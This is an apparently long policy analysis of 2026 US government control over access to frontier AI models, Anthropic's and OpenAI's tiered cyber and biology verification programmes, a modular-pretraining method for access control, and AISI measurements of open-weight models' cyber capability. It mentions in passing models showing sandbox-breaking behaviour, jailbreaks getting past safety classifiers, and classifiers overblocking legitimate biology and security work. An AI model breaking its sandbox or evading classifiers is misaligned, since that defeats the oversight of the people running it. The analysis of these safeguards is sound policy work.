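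It is reasonable to keep the tests secret, but not the whole procedure. A developer that knew the questions could train its model to do badly on them, and a detailed list of the NSA's concerns would help attackers. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) points to export controls, where the government has long published thresholds, such as the length of an encryption key, while keeping its own assessment methods secret.

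De Mooy also mentions a report that the administration told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments. CAISI's rating of the Chinese model GLM-5.3 came later, so any such instruction either had exceptions or didn't last.

### Thirteen days of restricted access

OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 on 26 June, when the agencies still had five weeks to write the framework. There were three versions: Sol, the most capable; Terra, the mid-range one; and Luna, the fastest and cheapest. OpenAI had shown the government its plans and the models' abilities beforehand. At the government's request, it was starting with a "small group of trusted partners whose participation has been shared with the government".

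The Next Web (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that the government was approving access customer by customer, and Quartz (2026) describes a "government-curated access list". OpenAI's wording could mean that it only sent officials a list of names, but its statement goes on to object to "this kind of government access process", which suggests that officials did more than read the list. OpenAI did not name the customers.

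OpenAI judged that Sol was better at finding and repairing flaws than at carrying out attacks, and that it stayed below the company's risk threshold. But OpenAI also said that the model was a big step up in ability and might pose unforeseen risks in combination with other tools, and gave this as its own reason for going slowly. It might therefore have released Sol in stages anyway, though perhaps not to so few customers.

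According to Quartz, CAISI carried out the evaluation, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer its questions. Sol's biology and coding skills drew attention, as did its cyber skills. The evaluation departed from the executive order, which had put the NSA in charge and mentioned only cyber tests. Officials also reversed the order's sequence, because the partners were already using Sol while the government was still testing it.

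OpenAI released Sol to the public on 9 July. The 13-day wait did most customers little harm, especially since they could keep using older models. The uncertainty was probably worse, because OpenAI could promise only that the public would get Sol in "the coming weeks". Rep. Lori Trahan, a Democrat who co-wrote a bill on AI oversight, complained that appointees were choosing companies one by one with "No law. No process. No oversight." OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees that the arrangement was not sustainable in the long term.

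### What CNBC reported and officials denied

On 17 July, after Sol's public release, CNBC reported in *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) that the White House had taken over from developers the decision about who would get new models first. It cited two people familiar with the matter, one of whom expected future releases to need explicit government approval of each partner, including releases through Anthropic's Project Glasswing and OpenAI's similar programme, Daybreak.

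A White House official denied this, telling CNBC that the government does not approve releases and that decisions on their timing and scope "rest entirely with the companies". This accurately describes the executive order, but it is hard to reconcile with what happened in June, when Lutnick sent Anthropic a list of the organisations that could use Mythos 5 and officials reportedly went through Sol's customers individually. OpenAI was free to refuse the government's request, but it had just seen Anthropic lose two models for nearly three weeks.

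The claim about future releases is weaker. It rests on anonymous sources, and *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) repeats it from CNBC without adding independent evidence. CNBC's source also said that the White House would approve customers through Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for software flaws launched that week. National Law Review's *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* explains that this project carries out a different section of the order and doesn't change the review of models. The source may have confused Gold Eagle with the model review because the Treasury, the NSA and CISA, the government's cybersecurity agency, have a part in both.

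### The clearinghouse for software flaws

Gold Eagle deals with the backlog of checks and repairs that had slowed Project Glasswing. If a bank and an electricity company both scan the same free encryption library, the volunteers who maintain it may get two long reports about one flaw. Officials want Gold Eagle to spot such duplicates, confirm that the flaws are real and have a team of government and industry engineers fix the most urgent ones first. Participation is voluntary. *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse* (Gold, 2026) reports that the White House declined to name the companies involved.

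Gold Eagle started on 14 July, twelve days after the order's deadline. The Treasury's statements suggest that it will focus on banks at first. Companies that share threat information with the government have some legal protection, but when the project started, the law providing it was due to expire on 30 September. The Congressional Research Service says that collecting sensitive data about models and threats in federal systems gives hackers a new target. This seems a serious risk for a list of unrepaired flaws.

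The clearinghouse does not replace approved access to a restricted model. As with Glasswing, companies without access benefit from repairs to shared software but get no help with their own code.

### Later models

The administration also reviewed GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's next flagship and the first model the company rated "critical" for cyber capability. Altman confirmed this in early September. The review wasn't mandatory, "But we of course did it", he said, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Astra*. He called the process productive. In these remarks, he didn't mention a list of approved customers like the one for Sol.

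Approved lists continued for Anthropic's restricted models. Anthropic offered Mythos 5.1 only to a set of US organisations, and Enikos' *Ο Λευκός Οίκος ζήτησε από τις OpenAI και Anthropic να μην διαθέσουν* quotes the company as saying it was coordinating with the US government to widen access at home and abroad. De Mooy wrote in August that roughly 100 organisations had access under the government's arrangements. In September, The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* described membership of the "trusted partner" programme as one of the most sought-after in corporate America, but nobody outside the administration seemed to understand its rules.

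The White House also asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the UK's AISI until the US government had tested them, according to a Politico report described in Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. The director of AISI confirmed in a letter to Parliament that it did not have Mythos 5.1, although it had tested Astra before release. A senior US official said that the government wanted to secure American systems first, and that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model that comes out".

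This is the clearest official evidence that the practice continued after Sol. It also at least partly contradicts the July denial, because a policy on who may see every new model affects the scope of every release. The security argument for the policy makes some sense if US agencies need a few weeks to repair their own systems. But AISI is an odd body to exclude, because it had published some of the best evidence on what Mythos Preview could do and might well find dangers that the American testers miss.

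The government's influence over customer lists seems to have narrowed since June, when it covered a model intended for the general public. Fable 5.1 was available to ordinary customers. Officials still influence access mainly to the versions with the strongest cyber capabilities.

### Companies, officials and the refused customer

Suppose an Ohio company that writes payment software for small banks wants to search its own code with Mythos 5.1 but isn't on the list. It can't look up the criteria, no official has to answer it by a certain date, and it can't appeal. The executive order also states that it creates no rights enforceable against the government.

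OpenAI answers that government approval should not become "the long-term default", because it keeps the best tools from people who need them. OpenAI also has a commercial interest in selling to more customers. The Ohio company might not do better if OpenAI or Anthropic decided alone. Anthropic described the sort of organisation it wanted for Glasswing, but gave the Indian payment companies that asked to join no way to appeal. The strongest argument for leaving the choice to companies is that a customer refused by one developer can try another, whereas a refusal by the White House could apply to all American developers at once.

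Officials have good reason to advise developers, and perhaps to veto a risky customer, because they know things developers don't. They may have intelligence about an applicant's foreign ties, as they apparently thought they did with SK Telecom, and they know which power stations or banks are most exposed. A White House official introduced Gold Eagle by describing the discovery of flaws at a scale "that we have not seen before". But this doesn't justify keeping the requirements from harmless applicants.

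Even people close to the administration disagreed about how far the restrictions should go. David Sacks, who co-leads Trump's council of science and technology advisers, accepted that there was "some truth" in the worry about Mythos. But after a Chinese company released a strong open-weight model in July, he warned that America would lose the AI race "if we bog ourselves down".

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objects to the government's discretion itself, arguing that the executive branch can withdraw a model without meeting a fixed threshold, publishing its reasons or allowing an appeal. Emil Michael, vice chair of the White House's AI task force, has said that the government would probably impose export controls again on a company that does not "cooperate". Cato fears that a president could use this power to punish a developer whose model he considers "too woke". It also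 argues that the First Amendment protects much of what people do with AI.

Cato's claim that a company cannot go to court is too strong. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, sued over the June order, and Anthropic could have sued too. The criticism applies much better to informal requests. If officials tell OpenAI they would prefer it to start with 20 customers, there is no order for a judge to cancel, and the companies left out may never learn that anyone considered them. No release is known to have suffered for political reasons of the kind Cato describes, but secret criteria would make such a case hard to recognise.

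De Mooy accepts that the government should review dangerous models but wants to bind that review to a procedure. After a fixed period, the developer could release its model unless the government invoked a specific legal power and gave written reasons. The Ethical Tech Project (2026), a non-profit that De Mooy advises, published ten similar principles. Allowing release by default would pressure the testers to finish. It could also let a dangerous model be released if the testers were short of staff, so it would work only if the government had a lawful way to stop a release at short notice.

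### Court orders and a new law

Anthropic wrote to California's governor, Gavin Newsom, on 15 October, proposing that officials be able to seek a court order against a model if a review finds a "serious risk", according to a Reuters report on CNA. Anthropic opposes a requirement to build "kill switches" that shut down a whole model, and would prefer to disable a single faulty AI agent or cut off a particular customer.

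A federal draft bill that reflects Anthropic's earlier proposals would have independent assessors examine developers regularly, according to Mehr News Agency's *تلاش آنتروپیک برای دخالت در قانونگذاری هوش مصنوعی*, which draws on Reuters and Politico. Developers could pay the assessors, provided the fee didn't depend on the result. If the assessors found an imminent danger from biological weapons, a cyber attack or a model escaping its developer's control, the Commerce Department could ask a judge to stop the model but could not suspend it on its own authority.

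In June, this would have forced Lutnick to show his evidence before Fable 5 went offline. Based on what is publicly known about Amazon's bypass, he would probably have lost. Anthropic has an obvious reason to like the idea, but that doesn't make it a bad one. Going to court takes longer than sending a letter, which could matter if someone publishes a universal jailbreak on a Friday evening, though US judges can issue temporary orders very quickly. The bill as Mehr describes it also has a gap. It gives officials no new power to suspend a model by themselves, but it doesn't clearly remove the export-control powers that Lutnick used.

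Senators were discussing a similar arrangement in September. *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (Ya Libnan, 2026), a reprint of a Reuters report, names the negotiators as Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Under the draft, the commerce secretary could demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable care and send government auditors to test its products. The government could also block an unsafe model, and the developer could challenge the decision in federal court. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) adds that the draft would override state AI laws.

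| Arrangement | Criteria | Time limit | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive order and current lists | Secret | 30 days for the government's review, none for the stage with partners | None |
| De Mooy's proposal | Public, both for models and for access | A fixed maximum, then release by default | To another government authority, for the developer |
| Draft bill close to Anthropic's proposals | Foreseeable, imminent risk of over $1 billion in damage or over 50 people dead or injured | Assessors report a danger within 72 hours; no limit reported for the judge | The developer can argue its case before the judge |
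| Senate talks | "Reasonable" precautions, not yet defined | Not settled | To a federal court, for the developer |

None of these would help the Ohio company very much. De Mooy's proposal would at least let it see the criteria and apply with some idea of its chances. The two court procedures deal with whether anyone may use a model, and in both the developer gets the hearing. A developer that is content with a short list of large customers has little reason to go to court for a small one. A law could help by requiring the government to answer each applicant in writing within, say, 30 days and to have a second official review refusals. That would take government staff time, but should be manageable for a few hundred applicants.

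Two House bills introduced in July each have sponsors from both parties. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) describes the Frontier Act, from Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte, which would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a developer's work in the face of an "imminent catastrophic risk". The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers to be able to shut their systems down, which could include cutting off users.

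None of this has become law. The Senate proposal had not advanced by 28 October, by which time Congress had left for its pre-election break. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reports that the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee had presented a separate plan for catastrophic AI risks. The Democrats won both chambers in the November elections, but it is still unclear what AI legislation they will pursue, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. Any bill that hasn't passed when the new Congress meets in January will lapse.

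Trump is another obstacle. He said in September that the government's existing powers were adequate, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers, or 67 senators if all of them vote. The Democrats will have 56. His administration has continued to rely on voluntary agreements. On 3 December it met the six companies that had signed its AI accord, including OpenAI and Anthropic, and set dates for them to hire outside auditors and introduce internal controls, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The milestones the White House announced don't cover which customers may use a model.

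## Verification programmes with tiers of access

Companies left off the customer lists for Mythos and GPT-5.6 Sol had little idea how to get onto them. On 6 October 2026, Anthropic launched an expanded Cyber Verification Program, which has published requirements and takes applications for three levels of access. The program merged Project Glasswing with an older verification programme, according to Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026), a reprint of a Reuters report. The older programme had relaxed the safeguards on the less capable Opus and Sonnet models for vetted security teams.

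### One model, two sets of safeguards

Anthropic released version 5.2 of Fable and Mythos on 9 November, and the two still shared one underlying model. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), organisations that work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for access to Mythos.

When Fable's safeguard classifiers detect penetration testing, exploit-writing or most kinds of biology research, an older model answers instead. Cyber requests go to Opus 4.8 and biology requests to Opus 5, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*. A programmer at an online shop can ask Fable to review the shop's login code and fix a flaw in it, but a request for a program that exploits the flaw would go to Opus 4.8. The programmer may still get a useful answer, though Opus 4.8 has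 its own cyber safeguards.

When Fable 5 came out in June, its safeguards activated in less than 5 percent of sessions on average, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* (2026). That average means little to a security researcher, whose ordinary work is what the classifiers are built to detect. In early testing, Anthropic recorded about 55 percent fewer blocks with Fable 5.2 than with Fable 5.1, with cyber blocks down about 60 percent and biology blocks down about 40 percent. Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before. If so, most of the blocks that disappeared were probably false alarms, but the figures don't show how many of the remaining blocks are too.

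Outside the restricted fields, the safeguards seem to make little difference to users. On a test of scientific work, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6 percent and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3 percent, and Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* attributes the gap to tasks that triggered the safeguards.

Anthropic's other results help explain why the programme also covers Opus. In a test with 1,829 published software flaws, Opus 5.5, which is on general sale, rediscovered 81.3 percent when run without its safeguards. That was more than the restricted Mythos 5.1, at 78.3 percent, but less than Mythos 5.2, at 89.6 percent. This capability is probably also why Fable's blocked cyber requests go to Opus 4.8 and not to the newest Opus.

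Large business customers can use Mythos 5.2 without joining the programme, but only through the scanning product Claude Security.

### The three tiers

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out what each tier allows. Defense Access covers incident response, malware analysis and checking whether a reported flaw is real. Red Team Access adds authorised penetration testing and the writing of exploits and attack tools. A red team attacks its own organisation, or a client's, to test the defences. Specialized Access is for testing systems whose failure could be disastrous, such as power grids, flight systems and interbank transfer systems.

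| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals on a paid plan | Testing firms, in-house red teams and government red teams | Organisations that test critical systems |
| Evidence | Verified identity and a description of the work | Also proof of experience in security testing | Also authority to test such systems, and a list of tasks that Red Team Access doesn't allow |
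| Approved users | No default limit for organisations | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Security duties | Multi-factor login, API keys replaced weekly | Phishing-resistant login, company accounts and devices, controls on outbound connections, background checks | Also single sign-on and managed devices with malware protection |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer | None |

Most of the security duties are meant to stop outsiders from using an approved account. An API key is a secret code that a program sends in place of a password, and a thief who copies one can use the account until the key expires. Replacing keys weekly limits this to seven days. From 15 December 2026, Defense Access will also require phishing-resistant login, which a fake website can't capture, and will no longer accept long-lived keys. Anthropic's instructions for the two upper tiers are contradictory,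 because one part asks customers to replace API keys weekly and another requires them to turn the keys off.

Some uses remain forbidden in every tier: mass destruction of data or devices, denial-of-service attacks (which overload a system until it stops responding), physical damage, extortion, election interference and anything the user says is malicious. A firm that sells denial-of-service tests therefore can't use Claude for that work, even if its clients consent. Biology safeguards also stay on for every member of the cyber programme.

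By default, Anthropic keeps Mythos users' prompts and answers for 30 days to look for misuse. Automated systems flag suspicious activity for people to review.

The US government helps review every application for Specialized Access. Anthropic doesn't say which agency is involved or what happens if the government objects. Glasswing members moved into this tier without a new review for current models. Anthropic says most operators of power stations or hospitals don't need Specialized Access because Defense Access covers their work. On 30 November, the company extended the programme to US public-sector security teams in a separate cloud region operated by US citizens (Anthropic, *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders*, 2026).

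### A small testing firm applies

A five-person firm in Lisbon that breaks into clients' websites and networks at their request, for example, would need Red Team Access, which requires an Enterprise or API account with Anthropic. The cheaper Team plan allows only Defense Access. The owner would apply for the whole firm and give its legal name, address and registration number. She would also need an original photo ID, such as a passport, and might have to take a live selfie with her phone.

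A better-known firm could prove its experience with a single item. This could be a testing accreditation, full membership of FIRST (an international association of incident-response teams), the right to assign numbers in the public CVE catalogue of software flaws, or recent credit in that catalogue for finding a flaw. Anthropic also accepts smaller firms that have none of these, but they need all of the following:

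- a business registration at least one year old
- public information about their testing services
- at least two testers with certificates in offensive security
- a redacted contract, test report or client reference from the past 12 months

The Lisbon firm can probably supply all of this. It must also attest that it has the required security controls and has run background checks on its staff. For five people who work on their own laptops, this could be harder than collecting the documents. Meeting the requirements doesn't guarantee approval.

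If the firm qualifies for Defense Access, it gets it while Anthropic reviews the rest of the application. It can then analyse malware or confirm that a reported flaw exists, but it cannot carry out a full penetration test. If Anthropic denies it Red Team Access, the firm can reapply after seven days with better evidence.

After approval, the owner creates a separate workspace in the firm's account and adds the testers. She can add only members of the team named in the application, so a temporary freelancer may have to work without Mythos. If the firm uses Claude through a cloud company, it gets access to Mythos about five business days later.

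The older, single-level programme had less to configure. Anthropic's *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!* (2026), an email the company Fintable received in September, unblocked basic penetration testing and bug hunting for one account. Fintable would have had to apply again for any other account.

### Client work and resale

The Lisbon firm still can't use its new access for a client. Approval covers only an organisation's own code and systems, plus independent research such as public bug bounties. To work for clients, the firm must register its testing as a "managed service", describe who operates the model and what clients receive, and name a company officer who takes responsibility. Anthropic aims to decide in about a week. If it met all its targets, the firm would wait about three weeks in total, but Anthropic admits that Red Team reviews are taking longer.

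In a managed service, the firm's own staff use Claude, and the client gets only finished work that the staff have reviewed. Since October, Anthropic has also accepted applications for products that customers operate themselves, provided the customers can't direct the model or see its raw answers. These products can use only Defense Access, and Anthropic must be able to keep the data. It doesn't yet accept any product in which customers can write their own prompts.

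These limits exist because Anthropic has checked the firm but not its clients. If the firm offered Mythos through a chat window on its website, any visitor could ask for an exploit, much as Chinese laboratories' customers reached Claude without accounts of their own. Hiding the raw answers also makes distillation harder.

Anthropic can remove a firm that serves clients without approval, but it may have trouble detecting this because a request that a tester wrote looks the same as one copied from a client's email.

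### OpenAI's programmes

OpenAI has a similar programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, and a counterpart to Glasswing called Daybreak. Escape, a security company that joined Trusted Access and Anthropic's programme in the same month, wrote that both solve the same problem, the dual use of security research. In *Anthropic Trusted Access For Claude Mythos 5.1 & Fable 5.1*, Liu, who had also enrolled with OpenAI, calls the two programmes similar. Escape and Liu know the programmes only as customers, and Escape's post is partly advertising, but they agree on the basic design.

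In November, Anthropic compared Mythos 5.2 with OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber on CyScenarioBench, a cyber benchmark. Mythos scored 76.3 percent and GPT-6 Cyber 61 percent. This is poor evidence that Mythos is better, because the two scores came from different sets of tasks.

Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) argues that the two developers now help decide which security companies get the best tools, in an industry where companies used to compete on talent, data and infrastructure. Having two programmes should help a firm that one of them refuses, but it probably won't if both developers ask for similar evidence.

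### Biology

Anthropic took longer to offer biologists a way around the safeguards. pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* describes a backlash among AI researchers in June, when they learned that Fable 5 would pass questions about biology, chemistry and cybersecurity to an older model. Anthropic later explained in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) that it had blocked almost all biology questions at launch, knowing that many would be harmless, because a more precise classifier would have delayed the whole model by weeks or months.

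Useful and dangerous biology can be hard to tell apart. To develop captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, scientists isolated the parts of a snake venom that make blood pressure collapse. A classifier given only this step could reasonably classify it as work on a poison. Anthropic also worried that people with bad intentions would disguise their requests as ordinary research.

In August, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules with advice from experts and retrained it. In the company's tests, the number of biology requests diverted to a weaker model fell by about 85 percent. People could now ask Fable about lab results, symptoms and coursework, but the classifier still blocked virology, toxicology and the design of molecules. Anthropic conceded that Fable was therefore not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. Later that month, *Expanding our support for scientists*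 (2026) announced free and discounted subscriptions for 10,000 scientists, but these don't help virologists whose questions the classifier blocks.

Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program gives approved researchers access to Mythos, Opus and Sonnet with more permissive biology safeguards. Approval in the cyber programme doesn't carry over, so a drug company that wanted to use Mythos to attack its own network and to study toxins would have to apply to both programmes.

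OpenAI has a comparable arrangement for biologists, described in its *Life Science Research Special Access Program*. It is open to "select institutions" that already have a service agreement with OpenAI, and the company reviews their biosafety and security controls, among other things. OpenAI acknowledges that its standard safeguards can hinder well-intentioned researchers. An independent biologist would have no obvious way to get access, though Anthropic's Defense Access does accept applications from independent security researchers.

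### What applicants reveal

Anthropic's programme requires applicants to give up some privacy. The owner of the Lisbon firm shows Anthropic her passport, which includes her nationality, and possibly her face. In June, Anthropic had to switch off two models because it couldn't tell which users were foreign. The new checks solve only a little of that problem, because they cover the applicant and the organisation, which vouches for its other users. A red team with 75 users could still include people whose nationality Anthropic doesn't know.

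The stored conversations are more sensitive. During a test, the firm's prompts may include a map of a client's network, working passwords and unrepaired flaws. Many clients would want to know that an American company keeps this material for 30 days and that its staff may read parts of it, and some contracts may forbid this. The stored material would also be valuable to a hacker.

Anthropic exempts some customers from data retention entirely, but in the cyber programme the exemption covers only internal work. The Lisbon firm couldn't use it for client work, where confidentiality matters most. Anthropic is developing an alternative, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, in which automated monitoring runs on conversations stored in the customer's own infrastructure. It is in private testing with Bridgewater, Salesforce and Stripe, and only "eligible" organisations will be able to use it, so large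 companies will probably get this protection before small testing firms.

Full secrecy for everyone would not work either, because Anthropic needs the records to monitor approved customers.

### Defenders who don't qualify

In June, Chris Boehm of the security company Zero Networks told Help Net Security that a capability limited to 200 organisations "barely moves the needle" for the industry. The October programme largely addresses his criticism. An open-source maintainer or a bug hunter can apply alone, and the two-day target for Defense Access is short. Anthropic has also considered small testing firms, which have their own list of evidence.

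An individual can't get Red Team Access, so a freelance penetration tester can't use the programme for the main part of the job. A firm founded six months ago also fails the test for small firms, unless it has something like a CVE credit in its own name. The credit is a strange substitute for a year in business, because it shows that a firm can find flaws but not that it is honest. A skilled newcomer could well earn one, since Boehm put the number of new CVE entries at over 48,000 a year, and AI tools make this easier.

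A foreign firm may fail verification however good its record is. An October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* listed several reasons for turning an organisation away, including the laws it operates under, the risk that access could be diverted, and the risk that someone could compel the organisation to share it. A firm could therefore be refused because its country's government can demand such access. Anthropic's ban on Chinese-owned customers rests on the same reasoning, but the programme gives Anthropic more discretion.

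Anthropic also said it was more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. It doesn't seem to apply this caution equally across countries. Booz Allen, a major contractor to the US military and intelligence agencies, had access to Mythos Preview under the earlier programme, and the new cloud region accepts work covered by US arms-export rules. This may be sensible for an American company, but a Portuguese contractor with similar customers at home would probably face a stricter review.

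The Specialized tier makes foreign defenders most dependent on the US government. If a French grid operator needs this tier to test its control systems, the US government takes part in deciding whether to grant access. Anthropic says it is working with the government to make more organisations eligible, in the United States and abroad.

### Approved customers who misuse access or get hacked

An open programme will also admit some customers who prove careless or dishonest. If each approved organisation had a 1 percent chance per year of losing control of its account, the chance of at least one loss in a year among 200 independent organisations would be 1 − 0.99^200, or about 87 percent. With 2,000 organisations, Anthropic should expect about 20 losses a year. The true rate is unknown, but a programme large enough to help most defenders must be able to withstand some break-ins.

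The rules for the upper tiers reduce the damage a thief can do. A stolen password isn't enough to log in, the limit on users reduces the number of people a thief can target, and controls on outbound connections make it harder to direct attacks from the firm's own machines. The firm attests to most of these controls itself, although Anthropic's software checks a few, such as the settings for API keys.

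An employee who decides to attack a former client is harder to stop, because they already have a login and an approved device. Anthropic looks for patterns across many requests, but the client's written permission is the difference between a penetration test and a crime, and Anthropic doesn't see that permission for each test. In-house and government teams must confirm that someone with authority approves every test in advance, which gives Anthropic a commitment it can enforce but no way to verify that they keep it.

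The tiers help here because most members get access only to the capabilities their work requires. A hacker who took over a hospital's Defense account still couldn't use the model to write exploits, unless a jailbreak got past the classifier.

### Removing an ability instead of blocking it

Jailbreaks matter because Fable has all of Mythos's capabilities. Training a separate model for each group of customers, with the dangerous material left out of the training data, would be safer. But five groups would need five training runs, which is too expensive at the frontier. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, propose a way to get the same effect from one run. Most of them work at the company AE Studio, and two work at Anthropic.

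Their method, called gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM), changes the layers of a language model that process each word after the model has looked at the words around it. Each of these layers gets one large core module and several small ones, each for one sensitive subject. The layer adds up their outputs:

output = core(x) + m₁ · virology(x) + m₂ · cyber(x) + …

Here x is the layer's input, and each m is 1 if its module is on and 0 if off. The core is always on. A developer could serve a virologist with m₁ = 1 and m₂ = 0, and an ordinary customer with both at 0. Four modules give 2⁴ = 16 combinations from a single model.

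This works only if knowledge of virology ends up in the virology module. Each training text is labelled by subject. When the text is a virology paper, the core and the virology module both run, and training always adjusts the module but adjusts the core only some of the time (half the time in the main experiment). When the text is general, training adjusts the core and sometimes switches on a random module, so that the core learns to work with or without it.

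Roland and colleagues measured the results with a "compute ratio". A ratio of 1 means the model predicts text in a subject as well as an ordinary model trained on everything. A ratio of 0.6 means it does only as well as the ordinary model did after 60 percent of its training. The ideal is 1 for permitted subjects and 0 for forbidden ones.

The first GRAM experiment used a model of 26 million parameters trained on children's stories, with four story topics standing in for dangerous subjects. GRAM scored 0.95 on permitted topics, compared with 0.96 for separately trained models. On one forbidden topic, GRAM scored 0.61 and the separate models scored 0.65.

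The more realistic experiment used a model with 800 million parameters and texts on virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for a company's private code. GRAM again came close to the separate models, at a fifth of their training cost. Roland and colleagues then tried to restore the forbidden knowledge by training the model on about half a million tokens (words or parts of words) from the subject. GRAM resisted this about as well as the separate models did. A rival method, meant to remove knowledge from a finished model, lost most of its effect.

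GRAM did particularly well when half of the training texts had no label. Its average score on forbidden subjects, where lower is better, was 0.60, while the separate models scored 0.85 because their training data included unlabelled papers. This could be an advantage, since nobody can label trillions of words perfectly. Removal also became more effective as models grew from 50 million to 5 billion parameters.

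With fully labelled data, a simpler method did about as well. It trains the main model first and then adds a small adapter for each subject. But performance generally fell when several adapters were used at once, which did not happen with GRAM's modules.

It is unclear how much of this would carry over to a model like Mythos. The largest model Roland and colleagues tested is small by frontier standards, and they trained only one at that size. They don't know whether the separation would survive the later training that turns a text predictor into a useful assistant. Their score measures how well a model predicts text, not whether it can break into a computer. Even a score of 0.6 may leave a model with a lot of ability, because models learn fastest early in training.

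Cybersecurity may be especially hard to separate from other abilities. The cyber texts in the experiment were academic papers, but a model that finds software flaws also relies on general programming skill, which every customer wants. Roland and colleagues accept that it may be impossible to cleanly separate a dangerous ability from a useful one when the two overlap heavily. Virology might be easier to separate, since most customers can do without it.

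Roland and colleagues also suggest that developers could delete the sensitive modules before publishing a model's weights. But they expect that someone with much more data or computing power than their test allowed would recover part of what the developer removed.

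## How far open-weight models trail the restricted ones

A security firm that fails Anthropic's checks can still download an open-weight model and run it without approval, and so can a criminal. How much capability they go without depends on how far open-weight models trail the restricted ones.

Evaluators measure the lag by giving open and closed models the same tests, finding the earlier closed model that the open one matches, and counting the months between their releases. Zhipu (Z.ai) released its open-weight model GLM-5.2 in June 2026. If GLM-5.2 solves about as many cyber tasks as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released in February, it is four months behind on those tasks.

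The estimated lag depends heavily on which tests the evaluators choose. It also measures time rather than ability, so a model only four months behind can be much weaker than the best one when closed models are improving quickly.

### AISI's study of July 2026

In July, the UK's AISI published its first comparison, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* It covers GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, each a candidate for the most cyber-capable open-weight model when it came out.

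AISI first used 70 short tasks, each testing one skill, such as finding a flaw, working out what a compiled program does, attacking a website or breaking encryption. It graded them by the experience a person would need. Eighteen require a technical background but little knowledge of security, 25 require one to three years in the field, 19 require three to ten years, and eight require more than ten. Each model got five attempts per task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt.

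GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, both four months older, at all four levels of difficulty. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older. AISI found the same matches when it allowed 50 million tokens per task and used its full set of 96 tasks, which makes it less likely that a tight token limit had hidden an advantage of the closed models on long attempts.

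AISI also ran the models on The Last Ones, the simulated company network that Mythos Preview had been the first to take over. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 of 32 and then stalled, which put it level with Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older than GLM-5.2. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and hadn't been among the best cyber models even when it was new.

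AISI considers the network results weaker evidence because it has only a few such networks. It also can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks the skill for the next step or because it loses track of a long plan. In *Import AI 465*, Clark (2026) suspects that open-weight models generalise less well than their scores on short tests suggest. Clark co-founded Anthropic, which sells closed models, but he could be right. A simpler explanation is that long tasks magnify small differences. A model that succeeds at each step 95 percent of the time would finish 32 steps in 19 percent of its runs, and one that succeeds 90 percent of the time would finish in only 3 percent.

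Overall, AISI put the lag at four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. The older figures come from internal tests and the new ones from only two models, so the narrowing is plausible but not certain.

AISI warned that the result doesn't predict whether open-weight models will repeat the large jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. GLM-5.2 had only caught up with models from before those jumps. If the jumps came from something hard to copy, open-weight developers could take much longer than four months to match them.

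The open-weight models were also much cheaper. At the developers' advertised prices, a full run on the simulated network cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. On the short tasks that Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 both solved every time, Opus cost $15.17 per task and GLM cost $6.12. On those that Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek both solved every time, Opus cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek cost $0.28.

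An attacker could buy about 71 DeepSeek runs for the price of one Opus run. The extra runs help only if DeepSeek sometimes succeeds. A model that finishes one run in ten has a 65 percent chance of finishing at least once in ten independent runs, but more attempts don't help a model that always stalls at step 11. Failed attempts might also alert defenders on a real network, but AISI's network has none.

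### Why CAISI's estimates differ

Two months earlier, CAISI, AISI's American counterpart, had estimated a longer lag, putting DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier (CAISI, 2026). In July, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model matched OpenAI's GPT-5.2 overall and Opus 4.6 in cyber skills.

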